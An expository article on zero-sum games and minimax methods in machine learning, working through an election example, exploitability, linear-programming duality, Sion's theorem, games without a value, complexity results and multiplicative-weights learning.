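# Zero-sum games and minimax methods in machine learning

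## What a zero-sum game is and what it means to solve one

A zero-sum game is a mathematical model of a conflict between two sides in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess, two-player poker and an ordinary bet all fit the model. The theory goes back to the mathematicians Émile Borel and John von Neumann, and von Neumann proved its central theorem in 1928. Machine learning uses the theory because many of its problems have two sides. A poker program plays against an opponent, and a classifier may face someone who tampers with its inputs. A network that generates images can train against a second network that tries to tell the generated images from real photographs. Researchers have also had pairs of AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In each case, one side tries to raise a single number that measures the outcome, and the other tries to lower it.

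Solving a zero-sum game means finding how each side should play and what number results when both play that way.

### A game with two moves a side

Daskalakis (2015), in *6.891 Games, Decision, and Computation*, uses an election as an example. A man and a woman are running, and each chooses a campaign theme. He can talk about the economy or society, and she can talk about morality or tax cuts. The table gives the number of voters, in millions, that he gains and she loses. By convention, he is the row player and she is the column player.

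| | Morality | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 | −1 |
| Society | −2 | 1 |

Suppose each candidate must pick one theme and stick to it, which game theorists call playing a pure strategy. He could lose 1 by choosing the economy and 2 by choosing society, so the most he can guarantee himself is −1. This is the *max-min*, the payoff the maximizer can guarantee when he commits first. She could lose 3 by choosing morality but only 1 by choosing tax cuts, so she can hold him to 1. This is the *min-max*, the payoff the minimizer can hold him to when she commits first. Because there is a gap between −1 and 1, no pair of themes is stable. If he talks about the economy, she prefers tax cuts. He would then switch to society, she would respond with morality, and he would return to the economy.

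Max-min and min-max agree if the players randomize. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's available moves. If he picks the economy with probability p, he expects 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against morality and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against tax cuts. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they cross, at p = 3/7, where both equal 1/7. If she picks morality with probability q, he expects 4q − 1 from the economy and 1 − 3q from society. The larger of these is lowest where they cross, at q = 2/7, where both again equal 1/7. Max-min and min-max are therefore both 1/7 of a million voters, which is the *value* of the game.

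Multiplying out the four cells gives his expected gain for any pair of mixtures:

1/7 + 7(p − 3/7)(q − 2/7)

The product is zero whenever he plays 3/7 or she plays 2/7, regardless of what the other does. When both do so, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a *saddle point*, or equilibrium.

The payoffs do not have to add up to zero. Kandasamy, in *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, requires only that they add up to the same total in every cell, as when two candidates divide a fixed number of seats. Subtracting that total from one player's payoffs makes the sum zero without changing either player's choices.

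### Why it matters who commits first

With pure strategies, he gets −1 if he has to announce his theme first and 1 if she does, a difference of two million voters. Committing first can never help in a zero-sum game. For any pair of strategies, he earns at least the worst-case payoff of his own strategy and at most the best payoff anyone could get against hers. No payoff he can guarantee therefore exceeds any cap she can impose, so max-min cannot exceed min-max. Farina (2024) notes in *Learning in games* that this inequality follows from the definitions alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem adds that the two values are equal when both players can mix and each has finitely many moves.

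The two plans are best responses to each other, so he loses nothing by publishing his probabilities. But if she could also see which theme the dice had picked before she chose her own, he would be back in the pure game, with a guarantee of −1. Choosing a strategy as if the opponent were going to read it first looks too pessimistic, and Daskalakis points out that there was no reason to expect two such cautious plans to be best responses to each other.

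### Measuring how far a strategy is from a solution

Suppose he tosses a fair coin instead of playing 3/7. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. Hers is now tax cuts, which gives him 0, while morality would give him 1/2. His payoff is 1/7 below the value of the game, and this shortfall is the *exploitability* of his strategy, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it. If she tosses a fair coin, his best response is the economy, which earns him 1, so her exploitability is 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, six times his.

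The *duality gap* is the sum of what the two players could each gain by best-responding to the other's current strategy. With two fair coins, his expected payoff is 1/4. He could gain 3/4 by switching to the economy and she could gain 1/4 by switching to tax cuts, so the gap is 1. The two exploitabilities also add up to 1, because in a game with a value their sum always equals the duality gap. Farina, who calls it the saddle point gap, notes that it is zero only at a solution. Computing the gap requires only the two best responses, not the value of the game, so an algorithm can use it to check its own answer.

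Papers use these names differently. For example, *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses "exploitability" for the average of the two players' gains, which would be 1/2 for the two coins. It helps to check the definitions before comparing figures from two papers, since a difference in definition alone can change a figure by a factor of two.

A player's *regret* is what the best fixed move would have earned over past rounds minus what the player earned. Suppose the candidates play four rounds. She plays tax cuts, tax cuts, morality, tax cuts, while he plays economy, economy, society, society and collects −1 − 1 − 2 + 1 = −3. Playing economy every time would have earned him 0, and society every time 1, so his regret is 1 − (−3) = 4, or 1 per round. When players drive their average regret towards zero, their average strategies approach equilibrium, so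 repeated play can be used to solve the game.

### What an equilibrium strategy earns

An equilibrium strategy guarantees him at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent. At p = 3/7, his expected payoff is (9 − 8)/7 = 1/7 if she chooses morality and (−3 + 4)/7 = 1/7 if she chooses tax cuts. Any mixture of the two also gives him 1/7, because its payoff is a weighted average of those two numbers. He therefore doesn't need to know whether she plays well, chooses at random, or has seen his probabilities.

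He also doesn't need to know which equilibrium she has in mind, if there are several. Daskalakis derives two facts about zero-sum games that justify the word "solution". Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Other games can lack both properties. In one of Daskalakis's examples, two friends each propose an outing and go only if the proposals match. Football is worth 5 to him and 1 to her, the theatre is worth 1 to him and 5 to her, and staying at home is worth nothing to either. Both outings are equilibria, but if he proposes football and she proposes the theatre, they stay at home, which is not an equilibrium.

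He may win less by playing for the guarantee than by exploiting her mistakes. Suppose she talks about morality in every campaign, whatever he does. Talking about the economy would win him 3 each time, while his equilibrium mixture still wins 1/7 on average. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calls the difference, 20/7, the best-response gain. A player who sticks to equilibrium forfeits up to that much against a fixed opponent. The election is an extreme case because when he plays his 3/7 mixture, both her moves give the same expected result, so he gains nothing from her mistakes. In larger games, a bad opponent often picks moves that lose even to the equilibrium strategy. Equilibrium play then profits from those mistakes, but less than a best response would.

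Chasing the extra money is risky. *StratFormer* (2026) warns that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. By the formula above, each unit of probability he moves from society to the economy gains him 5 if she always plays morality and loses him 2 if she plays tax cuts. Always playing the economy gains him 20/7 in the first case and loses him 8/7 in the second. If those are the only two possibilities, he should shift toward the economy when he thinks the probability that she always plays morality is above 2/7.

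The restricted Nash response, a 2007 method that *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* builds on, turns this into a procedure. It solves a modified game in which, with a chosen probability, the opponent must play as the model predicts, and otherwise she plays freely. At probability 0 the solution is the equilibrium strategy, and at 1 it is the best response to the model. In the election, he should play his equilibrium mixture when the probability is below 2/7 and the economy every time when it is above, with almost nothing in between. Richer games allow more gradual compromises.

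How much an agent can win depends on its opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker agent to exploit weak play and tested it on Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker with a six-card deck. The agent gained the most against the most exploitable opponents, such as reckless bettors. It gained almost nothing against cautious opponents, because even a best response to them would have earned little more than the equilibrium strategy does.

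### Testing whether a conflict is zero-sum

All of these guarantees assume that her loss is his gain, but real payoffs are seldom exact negatives of each other. Suppose her party gives her campaign 5 points for taking part and deducts 10 for every million voters he gains. Her payoffs in the four cells are then −25, 15, 25 and −5. Added to his, they come to −22, 14, 23 and −4 instead of zero, even though her preferences are exactly the same as before.

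Such changes of unit preserve strict competition. A two-player game is *strictly competitive* if any change to one or both players' mixed strategies that one player prefers is worse for the other. If one player is indifferent to the change, the other must be too. For decades textbooks repeated, without proof, that these games are only zero-sum games in other units. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved this for games with finitely many moves, showing that her losses equal his gains multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extended the result to games with infinitely many moves, provided that payoffs are linear in each player's mixed strategy.

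A single pair of outcomes that both players rank the same way is enough to show that a game is not zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects serve six months each if both keep silent and five years each if they betray each other. Both prefer the first outcome, so the game is not zero-sum in any units.

Failing to find such a pair among the cells of the table does not prove the opposite. Suppose that losing three million voters would bankrupt her party, so that this cell becomes −10 for her and the other three stay the same. She still ranks the four cells in exactly the reverse of his order. If each player chooses by flipping a fair coin, he expects 1/4 and she expects −2. The cell where he picks society and she picks tax cuts gives him 1 and her −1, so both prefer it to the coin flips. They share an interest in avoiding the landslide, but this becomes apparent only when mixtures are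 compared as well as single cells.

A complete test comes out of the proof by Adler and colleagues. Write down his gains and her losses, and rescale each list so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1. The game is strictly competitive exactly when the two lists then agree in every cell. (If one list is constant, the other must be constant too.)

| Outcome | His gain, rescaled | Her loss under the party's points, rescaled | Her loss with the bankruptcy, rescaled |
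|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, morality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Economy, tax cuts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Society, morality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Society, tax cuts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The test works because the two lists must be identical in a strictly competitive game. They must have their 1s in the same cells and their 0s in the same cells, or two pure outcomes would break the rule. Suppose they differ elsewhere, and take the cell where they differ most. Some mixture of a 1-cell and a 0-cell gives him the same payoff as that cell, so by strict competition it must also give her the same payoff as that cell. The average difference over the mixture would then equal the largest difference, which is impossible because the mixture puts some weight on a 1-cell, where the difference is zero. The rescaling needs only the largest and smallest entries of each table, so, as *General Matching Games* (2025) observes,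 the work grows in proportion to the number of cells.

A failed test affects how he should play. With the bankruptcy in the table, he chooses the economy in equilibrium with probability 3/14 instead of 3/7, because 3/14 is now the probability that leaves her indifferent between her options. He still expects 1/7 if she plays her equilibrium strategy. If she talks about morality instead, which doesn't change her own expected payoff, he expects −13/14. His old mixture still guarantees him 1/7, but it is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

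Some games that fail the test still have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) describes a family of them, in which a player's payoff includes an extra amount that depends only on what the opponent does. Suppose a donor gives him the equivalent of 10 million voters whenever she talks about morality. He cannot influence the gift, so 3/7 and 2/7 remain the equilibrium. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows that, for a still wider class of such games, standard learning rules with suitable step sizes behave as they would in the underlying zero-sum game. The equilibrium is as easy to find as before, but it no longer gives him the highest payoff he can guarantee. He could now secure 1 by always choosing society, while the equilibrium mixture secures only 1/7.

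The opposite mistake is to treat a game with common interests as if it were zero-sum. Max-min exists in any game, and *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) restates the result that every equilibrium pays each player at least that much. Each of the two friends can secure a max-min of 5/6 by proposing the outing they like less five times in six. If both do this, they stay at home 13 times out of 18 and average 5/6 each. If they had agreed on either outing in advance, one would have received 5 and the other 1.

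## Checking that a game has a value and computing it exactly

In the election, max-min and min-max both came to 1/7, as von Neumann's 1928 theorem guarantees for any game with finitely many moves. Write aᵢⱼ for his payoff when he makes move i and she makes move j, and p and q for their mixed strategies. The theorem is then

max over p of min over q of Σ pᵢaᵢⱼqⱼ = min over q of max over p of Σ pᵢaᵢⱼqⱼ

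The usual modern proof also gives a way to compute the value. It treats each player's problem as a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities.

### Two linear programs

Suppose he announces that he will talk about the economy with probability p₁ and society with probability p₂. She gains nothing by mixing in reply, because her expected loss would be an average of the losses from her two themes, so he only has to check each of those themes separately. He chooses his probabilities to maximize u, the expected payoff he can guarantee against both. She chooses morality with probability q₁ and tax cuts with probability q₂ to minimize v, the most he can expect from either of his themes.

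| His program | Her program |
|---|---|
| Maximize u | Minimize v |
| 3p₁ − 2p₂ ≥ u (she picks morality) | 3q₁ − q₂ ≤ v (he picks the economy) |
| −p₁ + p₂ ≥ u (she picks tax cuts) | −2q₁ + q₂ ≤ v (he picks society) |
| p₁ + p₂ = 1, neither negative | q₁ + q₂ = 1, neither negative |

These two programs are *duals* of each other. The dual of a maximization problem is the search for the lowest ceiling on the objective that anyone can prove by adding up multiples of the constraints. To see this here, multiply his first constraint by q₁ and his second by q₂, and add them:

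u ≤ q₁(3p₁ − 2p₂) + q₂(−p₁ + p₂) = p₁(3q₁ − q₂) + p₂(−2q₁ + q₂)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the last two brackets, so u cannot exceed the larger one, which is the v of her program. At q₁ = 2/7 both brackets equal 1/7, which is also what his mixture of 3/7 and 4/7 guarantees, so both players are playing optimally.

The argument so far shows only that u cannot exceed v. The rest follows from the strong duality theorem of linear programming: if a program and its dual both have solutions that satisfy their constraints, their optimal values are equal. Both programs of a game always have such solutions, since any mixture satisfies the constraints if u is low enough or v is high enough. The two optimal values are therefore equal in every finite game, which is von Neumann's theorem. Von Stengel (2023) presents this standard derivation in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*.

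Some solvers require every variable to be nonnegative, but u and v may be negative. Adding a constant to every payoff fixes this. It raises the value by that constant and does not change the optimal strategies. Adding 3 turns the election's rows into (6, 2) and (1, 4). Dividing her constraints by v then gives a simpler program: maximize x₁ + x₂ subject to 6x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1. The solution is x₁ = 2/22 and x₂ = 5/22, with total 7/22. The value of the shifted game is the reciprocal, 22/7, and subtracting 3 gives 1/7 again. Multiplying x₁ and x₂ by 22/7 gives her probabilities, 2/7 and 5/7.

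Most software works with rounded decimals and would report the value as 0.142857. To get the exact fraction, one can identify which moves have positive probability and which constraints hold with equality, then solve the resulting equations in fractions. In this example, the equations are 3p₁ − 2p₂ = u, −p₁ + p₂ = u and p₁ + p₂ = 1, which give u = 1/7. A duality gap of exactly zero then confirms the answer.

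### A proof without duality

The proof above assumes strong duality, which is usually proved with Farkas' lemma: a system of linear inequalities has no nonnegative solution exactly when some nonnegative combination of the inequalities is a contradiction. Lynn Loomis found a proof in 1946 that avoids both duality and the lemma. Von Stengel calls Loomis's proof a favourite and thinks it should be the standard one in textbooks.

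Loomis's proof is an induction on the total number of moves. Let u be the max-min and v the min-max, with p his optimal mixture and q hers. If each player has one move, u and v are equal. In a larger game, his expected payoff when they play p against q lies between u and v. If, as in the election, every one of his moves gives him exactly v against q and every one of her moves gives him exactly u against p, that payoff equals both u and v, so u = v.

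Otherwise some move is slack. Suppose one of his moves earns less than v against q (the argument for one of her moves is the same with the roles exchanged). Deleting that move leaves a smaller game, which has a value w by the induction hypothesis. Since he has lost an option, w is at most u and at most v. If w were less than v, she could blend a little of her optimal mixture from the smaller game into q. Each of his remaining moves would then earn less than v against the blend. The deleted move already earns less than v against q, so it would still do so against the blend if the amount added were small enough. She would then have a cap lower than v, contradicting the choice of v as the lowest cap. So w equals v, and since u lies between w and v, u also equals v.

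Suppose he had a third theme, foreign policy, that moved no voters whatever she did. Against her 2/7 mixture it earns 0, which is less than 1/7, so Loomis's step deletes it, and the value of the game stays at 1/7. (A further proof comes out of repeated play, along with approximate algorithms.)

### Exchanging the order of play

Andrew Yao used the minimax theorem to analyze randomized algorithms. In his game, one player chooses a deterministic algorithm, the other chooses its input, and the payoff is the running time. A randomized algorithm is a mixed strategy for the first player. If there are finitely many algorithms and inputs, the minimax theorem gives Yao's principle: the expected running time of the best randomized algorithm on its worst input equals the average running time of the best deterministic algorithm on the worst *distribution* of inputs.

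For instance, suppose a ball lies in one of n boxes and an algorithm has to find it by opening them one at a time. Any fixed order without repeats takes n steps in the worst case. If the ball is equally likely to be in each box, every such order takes (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2 steps on average, so every randomized algorithm must take at least that many expected steps on some input. Opening the boxes in a uniformly random order achieves this bound. Proving the lower bound requires only the easy fact that max-min cannot exceed min-max. The full minimax theorem adds that some distribution of inputs always gives the best possible bound, so if an attempt to prove a bound this way fails, a different distribution may work.

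### Games with infinitely many moves

Prices, angles and the weights of a neural network vary continuously, so no finite table lists the moves. Let f(x, y) be his payoff when he chooses x and she chooses y. Maurice Sion proved in 1958 that max-min and min-max agree under these conditions:

- Both players' sets of moves are convex, meaning that they contain the whole segment between any two of their points. At least one set is also compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded.
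- For each fixed y, f is quasiconcave and upper semicontinuous in x.
- For each fixed x, f is quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous in y.

A function is quasiconcave if, for every number c, the points where it is at least c form a convex set. On a line, such a function may rise and then fall, but not rise again. A function is quasiconvex if its negative is quasiconcave. An upper semicontinuous function may jump only if it takes the higher value at the jump, and a lower semicontinuous function must take the lower value. If one player's set is not compact, that player may be able to get arbitrarily close to the value but not reach it. Every continuous convex-concave objective meets the conditions on f, and so does the expected payoff of a finite game, which is linear in each player's probabilities.

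The weaker "quasi" conditions matter when the objective is a ratio. Suppose a speech on the economy takes him one day, a speech on society takes two, and he wants to gain the most voters per day over a long campaign. His objective is expected voters divided by expected days. If she always talks about morality, this is (5p₁ − 2)/(2 − p₁), which rises more and more steeply, so it is not concave. But it never falls, so it is quasiconcave, and Sion's theorem applies.

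Loomis's original theorem was about such ratios, and the proof von Stengel gives suggests how to compute one. Subtracting r million voters from his payoff for each day he uses changes his rows to (3 − r, −1 − r) and (−2 − 2r, 1 − 2r). The value of this matrix game is (1 − 11r)/7. It falls steadily as r rises and reaches zero at r = 1/11, so he can secure one eleventh of a million voters per day. He still plays the first row with probability 3/7, while her probability of playing the first column falls from 2/7 to 3/11.

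The theorem's conclusion can easily fail if f has the wrong curvature. Suppose both players pick a number between 0 and 1, and she pays him (x − y)², the squared distance between the numbers. If he commits first, she picks the same number and pays nothing, so the max-min is 0. If she commits first, her best choice is 1/2. He then picks 0 or 1 and collects 1/4, so the min-max is 1/4. The payoff is convex in her number, as the theorem requires, but it is also convex in his, where the theorem requires concavity. Neural network objectives are rarely convex or concave in the weights, so the theorem usually does not guarantee that games with these objectives have a value.

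This game has a value if the players can use mixed strategies. If he picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, his expected payoff is (y² + (1 − y)²)/2, which is at least 1/4 whatever she picks. She can hold him to 1/4 by picking 1/2, so the value is 1/4. Irving Glicksberg proved more generally that if both sets of moves are compact and the payoff is continuous, the game has a value in mixed strategies, which are now probability distributions over infinitely many moves. The payoff can be discontinuous as long as it is upper semicontinuous in both choices together, or lower semicontinuous in both together.

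When the payoff is continuous, it is also practical to approximate the value by restricting each player to a fine grid of moves and solving the resulting finite game. If moving either player's choice to the nearest grid point never changes the payoff by more than δ, the grid game's value is within δ of the true one.

### A game with no value

In 1957, Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game that has no value even when the players can use mixed strategies. Each player again picks a number from 0 to 1. She wins 1 if her number y is greater than his number x by less than 1/2. If y equals x or x + 1/2, neither player wins anything. In all other cases he wins 1.

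He can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, and he cannot guarantee more. If his mixture puts probability at most 1/3 on numbers below 1/2, she can reply with 1. He then wins only with those numbers, so his expected payoff is at most 1/3. If his mixture puts more than 1/3 there, she can pick a number close enough to 1/2 from below that he still chooses a smaller number with probability at least 1/3. She beats all of those smaller numbers, so his expected payoff is at most 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

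She can limit his expected payoff to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and she can't do better. If she plays 1 with probability at most 4/7, he can also play 1 and win whenever she picks anything else, which gives him at least 3/7. Suppose she plays 1 more often. If she puts probability at most 1/7 on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1/2, he can play 0, winning with probability at least 4/7 and losing with probability at most 1/7. If she puts more there, he can play a number just under 1/2. He then wins with probability at least 5/7, because he beats her 1 and nearly all her numbers below 1/2, and loses with probability at most 2/7, so he again gets at least 3/7.

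Even with mixed strategies, the max-min is therefore 1/3 and the min-max is 3/7, so the game has no value. The cause is the payoff at the edges, where each player wants to get as close as possible without touching. The payoff there is 0, halfway between the values on either side, so it is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. Changing the rule for ties restores a value, but that value depends heavily on the rule. If he wins all ties, he can always win by playing 1, so the value is 1. If she wins all ties, the value is 0, because she can hold him to 0 by choosing 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and he can guarantee 0 by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. Anyone who sets up a game with thresholds should check the payoffs exactly at those thresholds.

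A game can also lack a value when the players have unlimited choices. If both players name a whole number and the larger one wins, the player who announces a mixture first will almost certainly lose, because the other can name a number that the mixture almost never exceeds.

### From linear programs back to games

Linear programs can be used to solve zero-sum games, which raises the question of whether the reverse is also true. In October 1947, George Dantzig explained his early ideas about linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with what Dantzig called an "eye-popping" lecture on duality. According to von Stengel, von Neumann conjectured that duality and the minimax theorem were equivalent, and people have commonly assumed so since.

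Dantzig published a reduction in 1951. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each unit it makes, each unit takes 2 hours, and 8 hours are available. The program is to maximize 3x subject to 2x ≤ 8. Its dual is to find the lowest price y per hour that still covers the earnings, which means minimizing 8y subject to 2y ≥ 3. Dantzig's game has one move for each constraint, one for each variable, and one extra:

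| | Constraint | Variable | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| Variable | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Extra | 8 | −3 | 0 |

The game is the same for both players, so its value is 0. If the numbers 2, 8 and 3 were all 1, it would be rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium probabilities are 3/13, 8/13 and 2/13. Dividing the first two by the last gives y = 3/2 and x = 4, which solve the two programs, and both have an optimal value of 12.

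The division is impossible when the extra move has probability zero. If the extra move also earns less than 0 against the equilibrium strategy, at least one of the two programs has no solution. If it earns exactly 0, the equilibrium strategy may not show whether a solution exists. For example, maximizing x subject to x ≤ 0 has the solution x = 0, while maximizing x subject to 0·x ≤ 0 has no solution because x can grow without limit. Always playing the first move is an equilibrium strategy in Dantzig's game for each of these examples, so a user whose solver returned that strategy could not tell which example had a solution.

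Dantzig knew about this case, and to exclude it he had to assume that if the extra move is a best response in every solution, then some solution plays it with positive probability. Von Stengel shows that this assumption amounts to a lemma by Albert Tucker that directly proves the lemma of Farkas, and with it duality. Assuming it therefore defeats the purpose of deriving duality from games.

Several people have since closed the gap. Ilan Adler showed in 2013 how to use any algorithm for zero-sum games either to solve a linear program or to certify that it has no optimal solution. Benjamin Brooks and Philip Reny constructed a different game, whose solution directly contains either an optimal solution or a certificate that none exists. Von Stengel added a single row to Dantzig's table, so that every max-min strategy of the new game gives either a pair of optimal solutions or a proof that no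 such pair exists. He also simplified part of Adler's work into a direct proof of duality from the minimax theorem. That proof first finds all the variables that can be positive in some solution, eliminates them by linear algebra, and applies a theorem equivalent to the minimax theorem to the rest.

### How many steps an exact solution takes

Since each problem reduces to the other, progress on linear programming is also progress on games. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan used the ellipsoid method to show that linear programming can be solved in *weakly polynomial* time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this bound on the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of bits needed to write the data, as well as on the numbers of variables and constraints. For a game, replacing a payoff of 3 with 3.00000001 raises the bound, even though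 the players have no more moves than before. A *strongly polynomial* algorithm has a bound that depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints.

The ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open problems in mathematics is whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) gives one for programs with at most two nonzero entries in each row, or in each column, of the constraint matrix. Games with three or more moves on each side usually fall outside that class. The general problem was still open in February 2026, when Natura (2026) proved in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* that a short path to the solution always exists if an algorithm may cut across the set of feasible solutions instead of following its edges. How to find such a path efficiently remained open.

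On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm produced by an internal AI model. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the algorithm is deterministic and that the proof assistant Lean has checked key claims in the 58-page paper. For a matrix game, the algorithm can find the exact value and a pair of exact equilibrium strategies in a number of arithmetic operations that is at most polynomial in the number of moves, however many digits the payoffs have.

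This guarantee covers the worst case and may not make solvers faster. The same release contained a negative result about the simplex method, Dantzig's algorithm, which is still a standard choice in practice. In its textbook form, the method walks along edges from corner to corner of the feasible set. OpenAI proved that the shortest such walk between two corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of constraints, so the textbook method cannot run in polynomial time. Huiberts doubts that this matters much in practice, since the smallest counterexample has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and real implementations do not behave like the textbook version. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that simplex methods run in polynomial time if they slightly perturb the constraints' bounds.

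The size of the table is still a limit. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, in which chance helps determine the next position and both players see everything. The linear programming result would not have been enough for these games, because a pure strategy must specify a choice for every position and the table needs a row for each strategy. A player with two choices in each of 20 positions has about a million pure strategies, and one with 40 such positions has about a trillion.

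## Solving a game by playing it repeatedly

Solving a game by linear programming requires the whole table of payoffs, but repeated play does not. Two players can start from any mixed strategies, play many rounds, and shift probability after each round toward the moves that have done well. If both keep their regret low, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Each player needs to know only what their own moves would have earned in each round, so the method works even when nobody knows the payoffs in advance.

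### Multiplicative weights

The standard rule for playing this way is *multiplicative weights*. The player keeps a positive weight for each move, starting at 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Divide each weight by the total of the weights, and play the resulting mixed strategy.
2. Find out what each move would have earned against the opponent's strategy in that round.
3. Multiply each weight by a fixed factor, greater than 1, raised to the power of that payoff.

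A player who wants to keep the payoff low divides instead of multiplying in the third step. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, adapted the rule from a method that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth designed for combining predictions.

Suppose he uses a factor of 1.1 in the election, so that each million voters gained multiplies a theme's weight by 1.1. Suppose also that she sees his probabilities each round and picks her best response. In round 1 he plays each theme with probability 1/2, and she talks about tax cuts. The economy would have cost him 1, so its weight falls to 1/1.1 = 0.909. Society would have gained him 1, so its weight rises to 1.1. His new probability of choosing the economy is 0.909/2.009 = 0.452. The first seven rounds go as follows:

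| Round | His probability of the economy | Her reply | His expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Tax cuts | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.452 | Tax cuts | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.406 | Morality | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.524 | Tax cuts | −0.048 |
| 5 | 0.476 | Tax cuts | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.429 | Tax cuts | 0.142 |
| 7 | 0.383 | Morality | −0.085 |

After round 7 his two weights are equal again, so the same seven rounds repeat forever. She chooses morality in two of the seven rounds, which is exactly her equilibrium strategy. His average is 0.453, above the equilibrium probability of 3/7 = 0.429, and its exploitability is 0.049. Smaller steps give a more accurate answer but take longer to reach it. With a factor of 1.01, his average settles near 0.433 and its exploitability falls to 0.009, but he needs about a dozen rounds to get there from 1/2.

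The rule also adapts to weak opponents. If she talked about morality every time, he would be choosing the economy with probability above 0.99 by round 11 and winning almost 3 per round instead of the 1/7 that his equilibrium mixture earns.

A short proof limits how much regret the rule can build up. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that he has n moves, and that the factor is 1 + δ. For any payoff x in that range, (1 + δ)ˣ is at most 1 + δx. In a round where he expects to earn g, the total weight therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + δg, which is at most e^(δg). If he expects to earn G over T rounds, the total weight ends up no higher than n·e^(δG). It must also be at least as large as the weight of the best fixed move, which is (1 + δ)ᴮ if that move would have earned B. Taking logarithms gives

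B·ln(1 + δ) ≤ ln n + δG

Since ln(1 + δ) is at least δ − δ²/2 and B is at most T, his regret B − G is at most (ln n)/δ + δT/2. Setting δ = √(2 ln n / T) minimizes this bound, giving a regret of at most √(2T ln n), or √(2 ln n / T) per round. The bound holds however she plays, even if she knows his rule and sees his probabilities before she moves.

Freund and Schapire note in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997) that no rule can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the general case.

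### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose now that both players keep their regret low for T rounds. Let g be his average expected payoff per round, p̄ his average mixture and q̄ hers. Payoffs are linear in her mixture, so the average payoff of a fixed move over the T rounds is the same as its payoff against q̄. His average regret is therefore

(his best payoff against q̄) − g

and hers is

g − (the lowest payoff she can hold p̄ to)

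Adding the two average regrets cancels g and leaves what he earns with his best response to q̄ minus what he earns with p̄ against her best response. This difference is the duality gap of the two averages, so if both average regrets shrink towards zero, the averages approach equilibrium.

This also proves the minimax theorem. Her average strategy q̄ caps his payoff, and his average strategy p̄ guarantees him a minimum. The min-max is no higher than the cap, and the max-min is no lower than the guarantee, so they differ by at most the duality gap. Multiplicative weights makes that gap as small as we like when T is large enough. The min-max and max-min do not depend on T, so they must be equal. The proof uses neither linear programming duality nor Loomis's induction. Freund and Schapire published it in 1996 and developed it in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

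An older way to solve a game by playing it is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player assumes that the opponent will keep mixing moves in the proportions seen so far, and plays a best response. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these proportions converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Grigoriadis and Khachiyan later gave a randomized version that solves such games efficiently. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* identifies this version with multiplicative weights and calls it "a soft version of fictitious play". As the factor in multiplicative weights grows, the move with the best record takes nearly all the probability, and the rule turns into fictitious play.

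The softness protects him against an opponent who knows his rule. Under fictitious play, he chooses a single theme each round, so an opponent who knows the rule can always pick the best reply, and he loses at least 1 every time. Some fixed theme would have averaged at least 1/7 whatever she did, so his average regret stays at least 8/7 per round. Fictitious play finds the equilibrium when both players follow it, but it gives him no guarantee against an opponent who plays differently.

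### What an approximate solution costs

In Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), one player uses multiplicative weights and the other plays a best response each round. The second player sees the first player's mixture before responding and so never has positive regret, which means the duality gap is at most the first player's average regret. Playing 2 ln n / ε² rounds is enough to reduce the gap to ε.

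For a game with 1,000 moves a side and payoffs between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 2 × ln(1,000) / 0.01², or about 138,000 rounds. Finding the best response in each round takes one pass through the table's million entries, so the whole computation takes about 140 billion multiplications, perhaps a minute on a laptop. If both players used multiplicative weights, their regrets would add up and the same guarantee would take four times as many rounds.

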